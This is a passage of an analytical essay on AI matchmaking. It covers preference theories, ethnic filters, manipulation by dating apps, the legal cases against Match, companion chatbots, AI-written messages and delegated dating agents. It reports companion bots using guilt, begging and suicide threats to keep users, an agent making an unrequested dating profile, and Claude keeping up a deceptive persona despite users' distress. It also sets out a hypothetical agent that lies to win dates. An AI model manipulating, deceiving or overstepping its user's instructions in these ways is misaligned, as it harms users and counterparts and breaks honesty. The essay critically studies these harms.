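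According to desire theories, Nora's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many versions count only the desires she would have if she were calm and well informed, because people can want things that turn out to be bad for them. The app would then serve Nora's wellbeing by satisfying her preferences, but it would have to find out which ones count.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as love, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. This explains why a lonely person might be missing something even if they have stopped wanting company. The problem for AI matchmaking is that a dating company would decide what goes on the list.

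Nora's evenings are unpleasant, they are not getting her the relationship she wants, and they contain no love, so an app can count them as going badly without settling this debate.

AI researchers face a similar choice when they define alignment as satisfying a user's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, so it is unclear which should have authority. Nora, for example, wants to see the next profile, to meet an attractive man and to grow old with someone. Using a system also helps shape what people want, so an app that satisfied every wish Nora expressed might have helped create some of them.

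*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects preferences as the basic target of alignment. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected agree on. This fits matchmaking well, because a matchmaker serves two people. Adding up their preferences could justify misleading Victor if Nora gained enough, whereas a reasonable standard for matchmakers would forbid lying to either of them.

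### Casual dates, bad habits and long shots

Tess wants only casual dates, and her choices match what she says. An app has no good evidence that she would be happier in a relationship, though an objective-list theory might imply that she is missing something. Studies of happy couples don't provide that evidence, because we can learn little from them about people who don't want a relationship. The app should look for others who want the same as Tess, and shouldn't introduce her to Nora's Victor without telling him what she is looking for.

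Paul keeps falling for charming, unreliable men who hurt him. If he has told the app that he wants to break the habit, it can show him fewer of them even while he keeps liking their profiles. If he hasn't, the app would have to infer the pattern from a few past relationships and guess which new men fit it, and such predictions are weak. It would also penalise strangers for resembling his exes. The app could reasonably ask Paul about the pattern. But it should exclude any man whom other users have reported for abuse, whatever Paul prefers.

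Leo writes only to women who are far more sought-after than he is. Many people do a milder version of this. Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, analysed a month of messages on a free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They ranked users by how many first messages they received, giving more weight to messages from sought-after users. On average, men wrote to women who ranked 26 percentage points higher than they did, and women wrote to men who ranked 23 points higher.

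Replies became rarer as the gap in desirability grew. When men wrote to women who ranked above them, the reply rate never exceeded 21%, but even the most sought-after people sometimes answered. Bruch and Newman conclude that writing to two or three times as many people is a modest effort for a date with someone more desirable.

Whether this is a small burden for Leo depends on how he takes being ignored. An app that quietly replaced these women with more "realistic" ones would take away a chance he may value. The women's interests give the app a stronger reason to hold him back. The most popular person in the study, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 first messages in the month, or about one every half hour, day and night. The app could limit how many such messages Leo sends and tell him roughly how often each woman replies, so he can decide which are worth sending.

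Matching everyone with people of their own rank has another drawback. In all four cities, desirability depended on ethnicity as well as age and education, so the app would build other users' ethnic preferences into Leo's list.

### Ethnic preferences

When a user filters out an ethnic group, their stated wish and their choices usually agree. The filter may still make the user worse off by hiding people they would have liked. It also affects the people it hides, who can lose many introductions if enough users set the same filter.

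Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Desire*, argue that dating apps can change such patterns "without overriding users' decisional autonomy". Lefkowitz (2018), in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends*, reports that they suggest apps post messages that encourage inclusion, use algorithms that don't discriminate, and let people describe themselves in terms other than race. The gay dating app Hornet, for example, bars users from mentioning racial preferences in their profiles.

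They argue, in part, that these preferences can change. Lefkowitz reports that users who receive a message from someone of another race become more likely to take part in interracial exchanges. Apps can also impose a preference that a user doesn't have. In 2016, a reporter found that Coffee Meets Bagel showed people only partners of their own race, even if they had said they had no preference.

*From Academia App Designs Not Neutral on Race Issues*, an article in the trade publication Global Dating Insights, objected that this approach treats single people as malleable. It quoted the researchers' call for apps to "consciously and purposefully intervene" in intimate decisions, and argued that it would be wrong to encourage a conservative Jewish user to date outside their religion.

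Removing a filter can make a search much longer, though users can still turn anyone down. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021), which simulates several of the proposals, notes that people may have more trouble finding the partners they want. The burden is heaviest for members of small groups. If 5% of users share someone's background, that person would have to look through about 20 profiles to find one of them. An app could reasonably keep a filter for religion, or let members of a minority look for one another, while refusing to let users exclude particular ethnic groups.

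Removing the ethnicity filter also doesn't change the ranking, and an algorithm can sort people by ethnicity without ever receiving it as data. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, OkCupid's Christian Rudder has explained that the site's match scores were the best way to predict a user's race.

The Dutch dating app Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so users can't get around a bad ranking by swiping for longer. Its algorithm used profile texts and past likes, but had no access to photos or ethnicity. After some users complained of too little ethnic diversity, Breeze came to believe that it was showing dark-skinned people less often, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct this (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

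In 2023, the Institute concluded that Breeze was not only allowed but required to stop its app from amplifying users' ethnic preferences. Users are free to act on those preferences when they choose a date, but the Institute found that the app's amplification was indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It also decided that correcting the effect would not count as favouring dark-skinned users, since it would only make their position more equal.

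The ruling is advisory. The Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without a statistical test, and it did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but Breeze had not argued this.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that it is unclear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences if it doesn't amplify them. An invented example shows how hard it is to distinguish reproducing preferences from amplifying them. Suppose an app has two equally large groups of women and 900 places to fill on men's lists. Men like 50% of the women they see from group A and 40% from group B.

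| How the app divides the places | Places for A and B | Likes for A and B | A's likes for each like B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 450 and 450 | 225 and 180 | 1.25 |
| In proportion to how often men like each group | 500 and 400 | 250 and 160 | 1.56 |
| To the group men like more | 900 and 0 | 450 and 0 | B gets none |

Dividing the places equally preserves the men's preference without amplifying it. Dividing them in proportion to popularity counts the preference twice, once when the app chooses whom to show and again when the men respond. The last row shows what a simple ranking by predicted likes would produce if the app knew nothing else about the women. In this example, equal exposure produces a tenth fewer likes than that ranking.

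Breeze can't easily measure the gap, because European data protection law generally bans processing data on ethnicity. It could ask users for consent, but those who agreed might not be typical. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing popularity bias instead, which requires no ethnic data and would remove whatever part of the discrimination comes from that bias.

### The objection from paternalism

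The case for limiting ethnic filters is mostly that they harm other people. An app that hides Sean from Nora for her own good, without her agreement, is being paternalistic and needs a different justification.

The objection to this is strong. The app can't predict very well who Nora would be happy with, and she has to live with the result. She may learn something from a bad date that she couldn't have learned from an algorithm. A company could also persuade itself that whatever keeps her subscribed is good for her.

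No ranking is neutral, since somebody has to be first on Nora's list, but that doesn't justify hiding Sean. The app can put Victor first, tell her why, and leave Sean where she can find him.

The app could also ask what she wants when she has time to think. On a Sunday afternoon, it might show her the men she liked that week and ask whether her late-night likes should count for less. If she says yes, discounting them is no more paternalistic than hiding a friend's cigarettes at the friend's request. She may give the answer she thinks she ought to give, especially if the question suggests it. That is a reason to ask about particular men, and to ask again after she has met some of them.

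User controls raise a similar difficulty. Suppose Nora asks the app to close at 11 p.m. If she can cancel this with one tap, it will probably fail on the nights when she needs it, but if she can never cancel it, she loses a decision that should be hers. Making any change take effect the next morning would let her decide when she is calmer and still leave her free to change the limit.

Luong proposes explaining to users how the AI interprets their behaviour. The app could tell Nora, "You mostly see men under 36 because of who you liked after 11 p.m.", and let her correct the inference. In related research on financial decisions, Luong and colleagues found that people could help correct an imperfect AI system's errors if they received clear feedback about their own behaviour and the system's responses. Dating may be harder, because Nora can't quickly find out whether a correction was right.

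Often the app won't have to choose between her wishes and her habits. A man of 34 who wants a lasting relationship would satisfy both, and the app could use her swipes to choose among such men. If she understands why the app recommends someone else and still wants to meet Sean, it should introduce them, as long as each knows what the other is looking for.

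## When does a matchmaker's influence become manipulation?

An app that puts Victor at the top of Nora's list makes her more likely to meet him. Every ranking influences people, so if all influence were manipulation, no matchmaker could avoid manipulating its users. Nora also wants the app to influence her to some extent, since she joined partly to meet men she would otherwise have overlooked.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on warning people about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them. The hidden objective matters most in matchmaking. Nora can see that the app recommends Victor, but she may not know what the company gains if she meets him.

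### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might include.

The first is incentive, which a system has if influencing someone increases its reward in training. Suppose a company rewards its algorithm whenever a user is still active next month. Notifications can make Nora hopeful, and hope can bring her back, so the algorithm has an incentive to make her hopeful whether or not she has good reason to be. The incentive also depends on the period over which the company measures success. An algorithm rewarded over several months might gain from turning Nora's swiping into a habit, while one rewarded only for tonight's likes gains nothing from it. Long-term measures are meant to discourage clickbait, but they also give a system more time to influence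 its users.

A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent, which a system has if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective. An algorithm can have intent in this sense without having a mind, and its intent doesn't excuse its designers. One way to check for intent is to retrain the algorithm after changing the consequences of its behaviour. If it stops sending notifications when they no longer bring people back, it was probably sending them to bring people back.

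Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation. People often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. Some philosophers describe manipulation as a kind of pressure, which fits guilt trips better.

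Harm is hard to measure because we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nora's tastes would change somewhat over a year even if she never opened the app, and someone has to judge which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The second answer is less reliable, since successful manipulation might also make people approve.

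Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition of manipulation. A reasonable one for matchmaking is that a matchmaker manipulates users when it systematically steers them for a reason it hides, or uses their weaknesses to wear down a decision they have made. Harm makes manipulation more serious but isn't required, since a matchmaker that tricked Nora into a happy marriage would still have manipulated her.

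### Hidden admirers and well-timed likes

Suppose six men like Nora's profile in one month. The app tells her so, blurs their photos and charges $20 to reveal them. Nora may find this annoying, but she knows what she is buying and why the company is selling it. Hinge's "roses" are similarly open. Michigan Public (2024) reported that users could pay $3.99 to send one to a "standout" profile.

Charging for access can still give a company too much power. Carroll and colleagues note that people who rely on a recommender can choose only from what it shows them, so hiding some results for the company's benefit comes close to coercion. It becomes manipulation if the company misleads people about what they will get. A 2021 lawsuit listed by Truth in Advertising alleged that OkCupid enticed people to pay to connect with users who had "liked" them when most or all of those users' accounts were inactive.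 Another suit, filed in June 2026, alleges that Match.com presents certain profiles as especially compatible without making clear before people subscribe that contacting them may cost extra. Subscription Insider's *Match.com Faces Proposed Class Action Over Paid Add-Ons* (2026) reports that the court has not decided whether this is true.

Now suppose the app charges nothing but holds back four of the six likes until Nora has stayed away for three days. The app has manipulated her without telling her anything false. Every like is real, and she eventually gets them all, but in the meantime she thinks she is less popular than she is, and some of the men may meet someone else.

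A ranking that optimises retention, like the MRet algorithm, can look similar from the outside. It shows discouraged users to more people, so they too may receive a like just as they are about to give up, but it is a like they wouldn't otherwise have had. The company could tell Nora that it was showing her to more people because she'd had few matches, and she would probably be pleased. It could hardly tell her that it had held back Victor's like until she seemed ready to quit.

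### Praise and discouragement

A matchmaker might also mislead Nora for a good cause. Suppose very few users have seen Victor's profile, and the company wants to treat him fairly. It can move him up Nora's list without saying anything untrue. But if its AI voice tells her it has an unusually good feeling about him when its prediction is only average, it deceives her about why it is suggesting him.

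Careful wording might not solve this. The voice could mention only Victor's good points, all of them true, and still leave Nora with a false impression. The OkCupid experiment suggests that such praise might even make their conversation go better, which would make any harm hard to detect. But Nora would give up an evening because of a recommendation that meant less than she thought, and Victor would have to live up to it. An honest matchmaker could say that few people have seen Victor's profile and that he seems worth a look.

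Lowering someone's expectations can be kind. Leo, who writes only to very sought-after women, may want to know how rarely they reply. But the app manipulates him if it exaggerates his poor chances so that he will accept whoever is available and it can count a match. To judge the harm, we would have to know what he would have believed anyway after several months without replies.

How the company charges affects which way it would want to push Leo. If it earns a fee for each date, it gains when he becomes less choosy. If it sells subscriptions, it may gain from flattering him, because overconfident users search for longer.

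### The allegations against Match

The best-documented case in online dating concerns automated emails. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Match Group over its Match.com site. People could create a profile for free but had to subscribe to reply to messages. When someone contacted a non-subscriber, Match emailed the recipient with phrases such as "You caught his eye" and encouraged them to subscribe. The FTC alleged that millions of the contacts that triggered these emails came from accounts Match had already flagged as likely fraudulent.

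According to the complaint, between June 2016 and May 2018 people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement of this kind. Some of them might have subscribed anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how many sales the advertisements caused.

If the allegations are true, this was manipulation on all four dimensions. Match earned money from the emails, recipients didn't know about the fraud flags, and some paid to hear from a scammer. The strongest sign of intent is the FTC's claim that Match stopped suspicious accounts from emailing existing subscribers. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* reports that Match responded by accusing the agency of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data".

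No court has decided who was right. In March 2022 a federal judge dismissed the love-interest claims without finding that Match's emails were honest. The judge held that Match was immune under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains the judge's reasoning that the harmful content was the scammer's message, which Match's automated email merely announced. The court docket on PacerMonitor shows that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which means the FTC cannot bring those claims again.

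Match settled the remaining claims for $14 million in August 2025. The settlement covers the conditions on a promised six free months, the suspension of users who disputed charges, and a cancellation process that Match's own employees had allegedly called "hard to find, tedious, and confusing". Match must change these practices but admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025). The settlement is therefore not evidence that the love-interest allegations were true.

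On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match, accusing it more broadly of designing Tinder, Hinge and The League to be addictive. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) compares swiping to gambling, because users can't predict which profile will bring a match. It also objects to notifications warning people that Tinder will hide their profiles if they stay away, and to limits on free likes (eight a day on Hinge at the time) that users can pay to remove.

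Match called the suit "ridiculous" and said, according to CTV News, that its business model "is not based on advertising or engagement metrics". That is hard to reconcile with its 2026 message to shareholders, which presented Sparks as a way to raise retention. But the gambling comparison proves less than the plaintiffs suggest, because people are unpredictable and so matches will be too on any dating app. The plaintiffs needed evidence for their further claim that Match deliberately makes the rewards elusive.

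The users' claims against Match Group never went to trial. The court ruled in 2024 that users had to pursue them individually through arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the case has since ended, as MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reports. The court did not rule on whether the apps are addictive by design.

### Confiding in a salesperson

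A matchmaker that interviews Nora can ask about feelings that a swiping app has to guess from her behaviour. She might say that she gets lonely once her children are asleep, and that her sister thinks she is too picky. This could help the matchmaker find a patient man who is free at weekends.

It could also help sell her a date. Suppose Nora hesitates to pay $15 to meet someone, and the AI voice reminds her that she has worried about being too picky. A good friend might say the same thing, but the friend earns nothing if she goes and would stay quiet if the man seemed wrong for her. To tell whether the matchmaker was advising her or exploiting an insecurity, we would have to know whether it would have said this without the fee. There is no evidence here that Known or its rivals do anything like this.

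A company could build such a system by accident. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of manipulation, and that training them on people's approval rewards whatever wins it. A matchmaker trained to get introductions accepted might learn to remind lonely people that they are lonely, because they then say yes more often. The company might not notice, because each user would hear a different pitch at a different moment.

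Users also have to trust the company with what they confide. In March 2026 the FTC filed a proposed settlement over allegations that OkCupid had shared personal information with a third party despite promising to protect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

### Companions that resist a goodbye

The closest evidence on emotional manipulation by chatbots comes from AI companions, which offer friendship or romance with the AI itself. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages and then announced that it was leaving.

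On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies exploit goodbyes to keep people talking. The audit only partly supports this. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. A character's clingy replies may come from a user's description or from romance novels in the training data. Flourish suggests, though, that a company can prevent such replies if it wants to.

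To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or carry on. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply had slightly different wording in the second experiment.)

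| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go and "grabs" their arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
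| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after the other replies. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. People repeated that they wanted to leave in about 75% of them, and answered politely, as they might with a human, in 43%.

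The hint was the most effective reply, and it did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. So a company can't count on angry customers to tell it when it has gone too far. People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so a tactic can work even on people who can recognise it.

The hint also kept people for only about 80 extra seconds, and the experiment didn't track whether they used companions more in later weeks.

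Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions kept asking for reassurance or ended every message with another question. One sent jealous notifications while its user was visiting her real boyfriend, and another threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships online, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is.

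Matchmakers might behave similarly, but this is an inference from studies of companion apps. A companion app sells conversation, whereas a matchmaker paid for each date earns money only when the conversation leads to a booking, so it would have more reason to say "give him a chance" than "don't go". The companion studies are most relevant to matchmakers that sell subscriptions and keep chatting with users between dates. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants worried about still being single at college, and her companion reassured her that she would meet people and added, "you have me". A matchmaker could say the same, and could also slow down the user's introductions.

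### How persuasive is AI?

General research on persuasion gives some idea of how worried to be. As early as 2023, Carroll and colleagues cited work by Bai showing that language models write political messages as persuasive as those written by humans.

Persuading someone to go on a particular date may be easier than changing their politics. Nora may have firm political views, but she has no opinion yet of a stranger, and she has asked the matchmaker for advice. The matchmaker also has to persuade her only once to earn its fee.

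Nora would know that the matchmaker was trying to persuade her to meet someone, but not that it had chosen him to fill a gap in the schedule or keep her subscribed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites research by Shen and colleagues that comes closer to this situation, in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed what people believed during everyday conversations about advice, at least in the short term. That could be enough to persuade Nora to go on a date, but the research doesn't show that a matchmaker could gradually reshape what she wants in a partner.

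## What changes when an AI agent speaks or chooses for a person?

An AI voice that persuades Nora to meet Victor mainly affects Nora. If she also lets it write to him for her, his impression of her comes partly from software, and he may not know it. The agent doesn't work for him, and nobody has asked him whether he minds.

### From a suggested line to a booked date

People usually start by delegating small tasks. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports that Hinge suggests opening lines and that Marie Lansley, the woman Known interviewed in San Francisco, asks ChatGPT and Claude to help her start conversations. If Nora picks one of three suggested lines, she still decides what to say. Victor learns that she liked the line, but not whether she could have thought of it herself.

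Software can also write the rest of the conversation. Apps such as Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI suggest replies to screenshots of incoming messages, according to Scientific American, and YourMove AI promises to put a user's texting "on cruise control". If Nora uses one of these apps, Victor can no longer judge her humour or her interest in him from her messages. A reporter argues in Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* that keeping a conversation going yourself can reveal whether you are compatible. Nora loses that chance, so if she and Victor have nothing to say to each other, they will not find out until they meet for dinner.

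When an agent screens candidates for Nora, she doesn't see the people it rejects. She can't notice that it has turned down everyone who spells badly, or that she would have liked one of them. The men don't know she never saw them, and may take the silence to mean that she rejected them herself.

If the men have agents too, neither person sees the first conversation. Nora might read that she and Victor both love hiking, without knowing whether Victor ever mentioned hiking or his agent just agreed with hers. These simulated conversations also predict only weakly whether two people will like each other.

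Finally, an agent could accept the date. Amata leaves this step to its users, who must each agree to a pairing and then buy a $20 "date token", Axios reports. Victor therefore knows that Nora read about him and thought he was worth an evening and $20. If her agent had accepted for her, he would know only that nothing in her instructions ruled him out. She might also be more likely to cancel a date she hadn't chosen, and Amata temporarily blocks people who cancel two in a row.

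### What AI-written messages do to trust

A report by Match Group and the Kinsey Institute found that 26% of US adults and 49% of Gen Z daters had used AI for dating help, according to The Next Web's *AI is writing your date’s messages*. Dating help includes choosing photos and writing profiles, so fewer people will have used AI for messages. In another Match Group survey, of about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39, roughly 64% said AI helped them with profiles and conversations, but 47% viewed AI negatively in romantic relationships, so at least a tenth must have said both. People may like AI help more when they get it themselves than when the other person does.

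Experiments suggest that recipients mind when AI writes a person's messages. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that learning AI had written a text generally made its sender seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. The effect was strongest for social and emotional writing, and weaker when readers could still see some human effort.

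*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people judged messages labelled as AI-assisted to be less warm and to reveal less about the sender's moral character. The paper's explanation is that writing takes effort, so an apology in someone's own words is some evidence that they are sorry. With AI help, someone who isn't sorry can produce an equally good apology, so the recipient can't tell whether it is sincere. If everyone used AI, people might have to write ever warmer messages to make the same impression.

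Readers in both studies were told about the AI, but people who use AI in dating often don't tell the other person. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which analyses accounts of AI use in relationships, found many users who had not told their partners. Among those who had, bad reactions far outnumbered good ones. People may be more likely to write about a disclosure that went badly, but the experimental results are consistent with this pattern. Users who disclose therefore risk a bad reaction that those who hide their AI use avoid unless the other person notices.

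People sometimes notice that a match is using AI to write messages. A woman in Virginia became suspicious when her Hinge match wrote "makes a playlist for every life moment energy", and he admitted to using Claude. Platforms do little to help. The Next Web reports that Match, Hinge and Bumble forbid AI-manipulated photos but not AI-written messages. Software for detecting AI text is unreliable. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, said of coaching outside its apps that "there's not much we can do about that".

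Many users defend having AI write their messages by arguing that a message is sincere if the feeling is theirs, whoever chose the words. But the recipient has only the words to judge the feeling by. One advice columnist, writing about a boyfriend who used ChatGPT for romantic texts, asked, "How much of him is actually in these messages?"

Whether AI wrote a message matters more for some messages than others. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old in San Diego, told the Associated Press that she would much rather get an AI-written goodbye after a few dates than hear nothing. A goodbye mainly has to convey a decision kindly, which AI can do well, while a love letter is supposed to show how the sender feels. Mason Naung, a student in Los Angeles, would accept AI-written icebreakers but called anything beyond them a "small red flag".

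### People who find writing hard

The argument from effort assumes that writing is about equally hard for everyone. Suppose one man writes a charming message in two minutes, while another spends an hour on an awkward one because he is dyslexic or is writing in his third language. A woman who takes fluency as a sign of interest will pick the man who made less effort. AI help would make the second man's messages a better guide to how he feels.

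Help from a chatbot can also make someone's messages a better guide to what they are like in person. Lansley says she finds it difficult to start conversations on dating apps but is comfortable doing so face to face. If a chatbot gets her past the first message, she comes across online more as she does in person. Someone with a disability that makes typing painful might stay off the apps without such help.

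AI help can also backfire. "There was so much social awkwardness in person," said a woman whose date had confessed to using ChatGPT. A shy man may still be shy at dinner, and someone who needs help with English online will probably need it there too. The second person would do better to write, "I use Claude to check my English," which explains the polish and shows effort.

The most important distinction is between an AI that helps a person say what he means and one that decides what he means. Suppose a man tells Claude in Portuguese that he liked a woman's story about her grandmother, and Claude puts this into good English. She has learned something true about him. She would learn very little if he had pasted in her profile and asked for something she would like. A ban on all AI-written text would treat both messages alike and would be hardest on people who need the help. Unreliable detectors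 might also flag people who wrote their own messages, merely because their English is unusual.

### Agents that date each other

In May 2024 Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of Bumble, described a future in which people's AI "concierges" would date each other. Instead of talking to 600 people, a user in San Francisco would hear about the three worth meeting. She introduced this as an idea for people who "want to get really out there" (Pringle, 2024, *Bumble’s Whitney Wolfe Herd says your dating ‘AI concierge’ will soon date*).

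Several apps have already let AI clones chat on their users' behalf. Volar, launched in late 2023, let users train an AI version of themselves to flirt with another user's AI before a date. Teaser AI let people train a chatbot replica to handle awkward early conversations, but its publisher withdrew it soon after its debut, according to *Robots for Romance*. On an app called Ice, clones could talk to real people, who could tell they weren't talking to a person. In *Are AI clones the future of dating*, Tan reports trying the app and finding most of the conversations "pretty dry".

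Bumble has since become more cautious. According to The Next Web (2026), its assistant Bee, unveiled in March 2026, is meant to learn what a user wants, propose one person, and explain the choice in a note. "We will not be leaning into AI as a replacement to human connection," Wolfe Herd says in Axios' *AI reshaping 1st dates* (2026).

Small developers have gone further. Product Hunt's *AFK.Love* (2026) lists a service whose agents "date" thousands of other agents so that users meet only "when the math hits 99%". The service launched on Valentine's Day 2026 and had two followers on Product Hunt. ClawKit's *moltmyheart* is an add-on that lets an agent create a dating profile for its user, swipe, and message other agents.

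The best-known case is MoltMatch, a dating site for agents. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks such as sending emails and buying things. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries an investigation by the news agency AFP, reports that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join a social network for agents "and other platforms". The agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began to screen potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he had not asked the agent to do this, and he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

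MoltMatch was so small that its third "most wanted" profile, "June Wu", had nine matches. The profile used photos of June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no agent and didn't use dating apps. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. But Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos. If so, this was ordinary impersonation, and Luo's case is the better example of an agent exceeding its instructions.

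Luo's agent could have avoided the problem by showing him the profile before publishing it. Fullerton reports that Hinge users already review everything friends submit to their profiles. An agent should take at least as much care with words that other people will take as the user's own.

The other person in the conversation also has an interest in consent. When Nora uploads screenshots of her chat with Victor, she gives a technology company things he wrote only for her, perhaps about his divorce. She could ask a chatbot for general advice without sharing his words, but an agent that handles the whole conversation has to read all of it.

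### Whose side is the agent on?

An agent loyal to Nora might flatter Victor, leave out her faults, or press him for a date before he is ready, but Victor wants to know what she is really like. If one company runs both Nora's agent and Victor's, it also has an interest in how many dates they arrange.

An extreme case shows how little protection the counterpart may have. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a studio had used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the studio was based in China and aimed the apps at Americans. During two weeks in April, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting.

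凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the studio kept up the deception. The studio told Claude never to admit to being a bot and hired people to take video calls. These workers also sent messages, choosing each one from three the AI had written, so the words were the AI's even when a person sent them. In a few of the conversations Anthropic checked, users revealed a serious illness or extreme distress. Claude recognised the possible harm in its internal reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic has banned the accounts.

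These personas represented nobody, whereas an ordinary delegated agent acts for a real person who may go on the date. In both cases, though, the counterpart is talking to software that follows someone else's instructions.

### One awkward fact under three rules

Suppose Elena plans to move abroad in a year. Her agent talks to the agents of ten men who would like to meet her. Four of them wouldn't mind the move, but six would turn her down if they knew about it. Three of those six have told their agents to ask about future plans. Each person pays the company $20 per date. These numbers are invented.

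| Rule for Elena's agent | Dates | Dates with men who would have refused | Company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the move | 4 | 0 | $160 |
| Stay silent unless asked, then answer truthfully | 7 | 3 | $280 |
| Say whatever wins the date | 10 | 6 | $400 |

The company earns most if the agent lies, but Elena may not benefit. If she hopes to find someone who will come with her, the six extra dates waste her evenings too. An agent that maximizes dates is pursuing a proxy for its user's interests, and it can fail her as well as the men. If she only wants company for a year, though, the lie might benefit her while harming the men.

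Agents that lie would also hurt users who have nothing to hide. Suppose one woman in five on the app plans to leave, and every agent says its user is staying. A man who hears this still faces a 20% chance that she will go, the same as if he hadn't asked. A woman who is staying has no way to convince him through her agent.

An agent that reveals things only when asked behaves much as people do on a first date, and many would consider this fair. The rule works differently between agents, because software can ask 500 questions as easily as five. Once users realise that agents volunteer nothing, they will want theirs to ask about everything, including debts, illnesses and past relationships. Refusing to answer won't protect Elena much if everyone with a harmless answer gives it, because her refusal will suggest that she has something to hide.

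Full disclosure has a similar drawback, because people normally reveal private things gradually, to someone they have begun to trust. Elena's move clearly affects whether a man wants to start a relationship with her, so he should know about it before he pays. That reasoning doesn't justify disclosing everything a stranger might hold against her, such as a past depression.

A company that runs both agents could often avoid the choice. It knows that Elena is leaving and which men want someone who will stay, so it could choose not to introduce her to them. That would save the men an evening and keep her plans private. In this example, the company would also earn $240 less than if it let her agent lie. For men who haven't said what they want, her agent could ask her whether it may mention the move before anyone books.

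### Replacing the conversation with a procedure

A platform could also ask each agent to rank the candidates and then apply a fixed matching procedure, instead of letting agents talk each other into dates. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared the two approaches in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, though with jobs and school places instead of dates.

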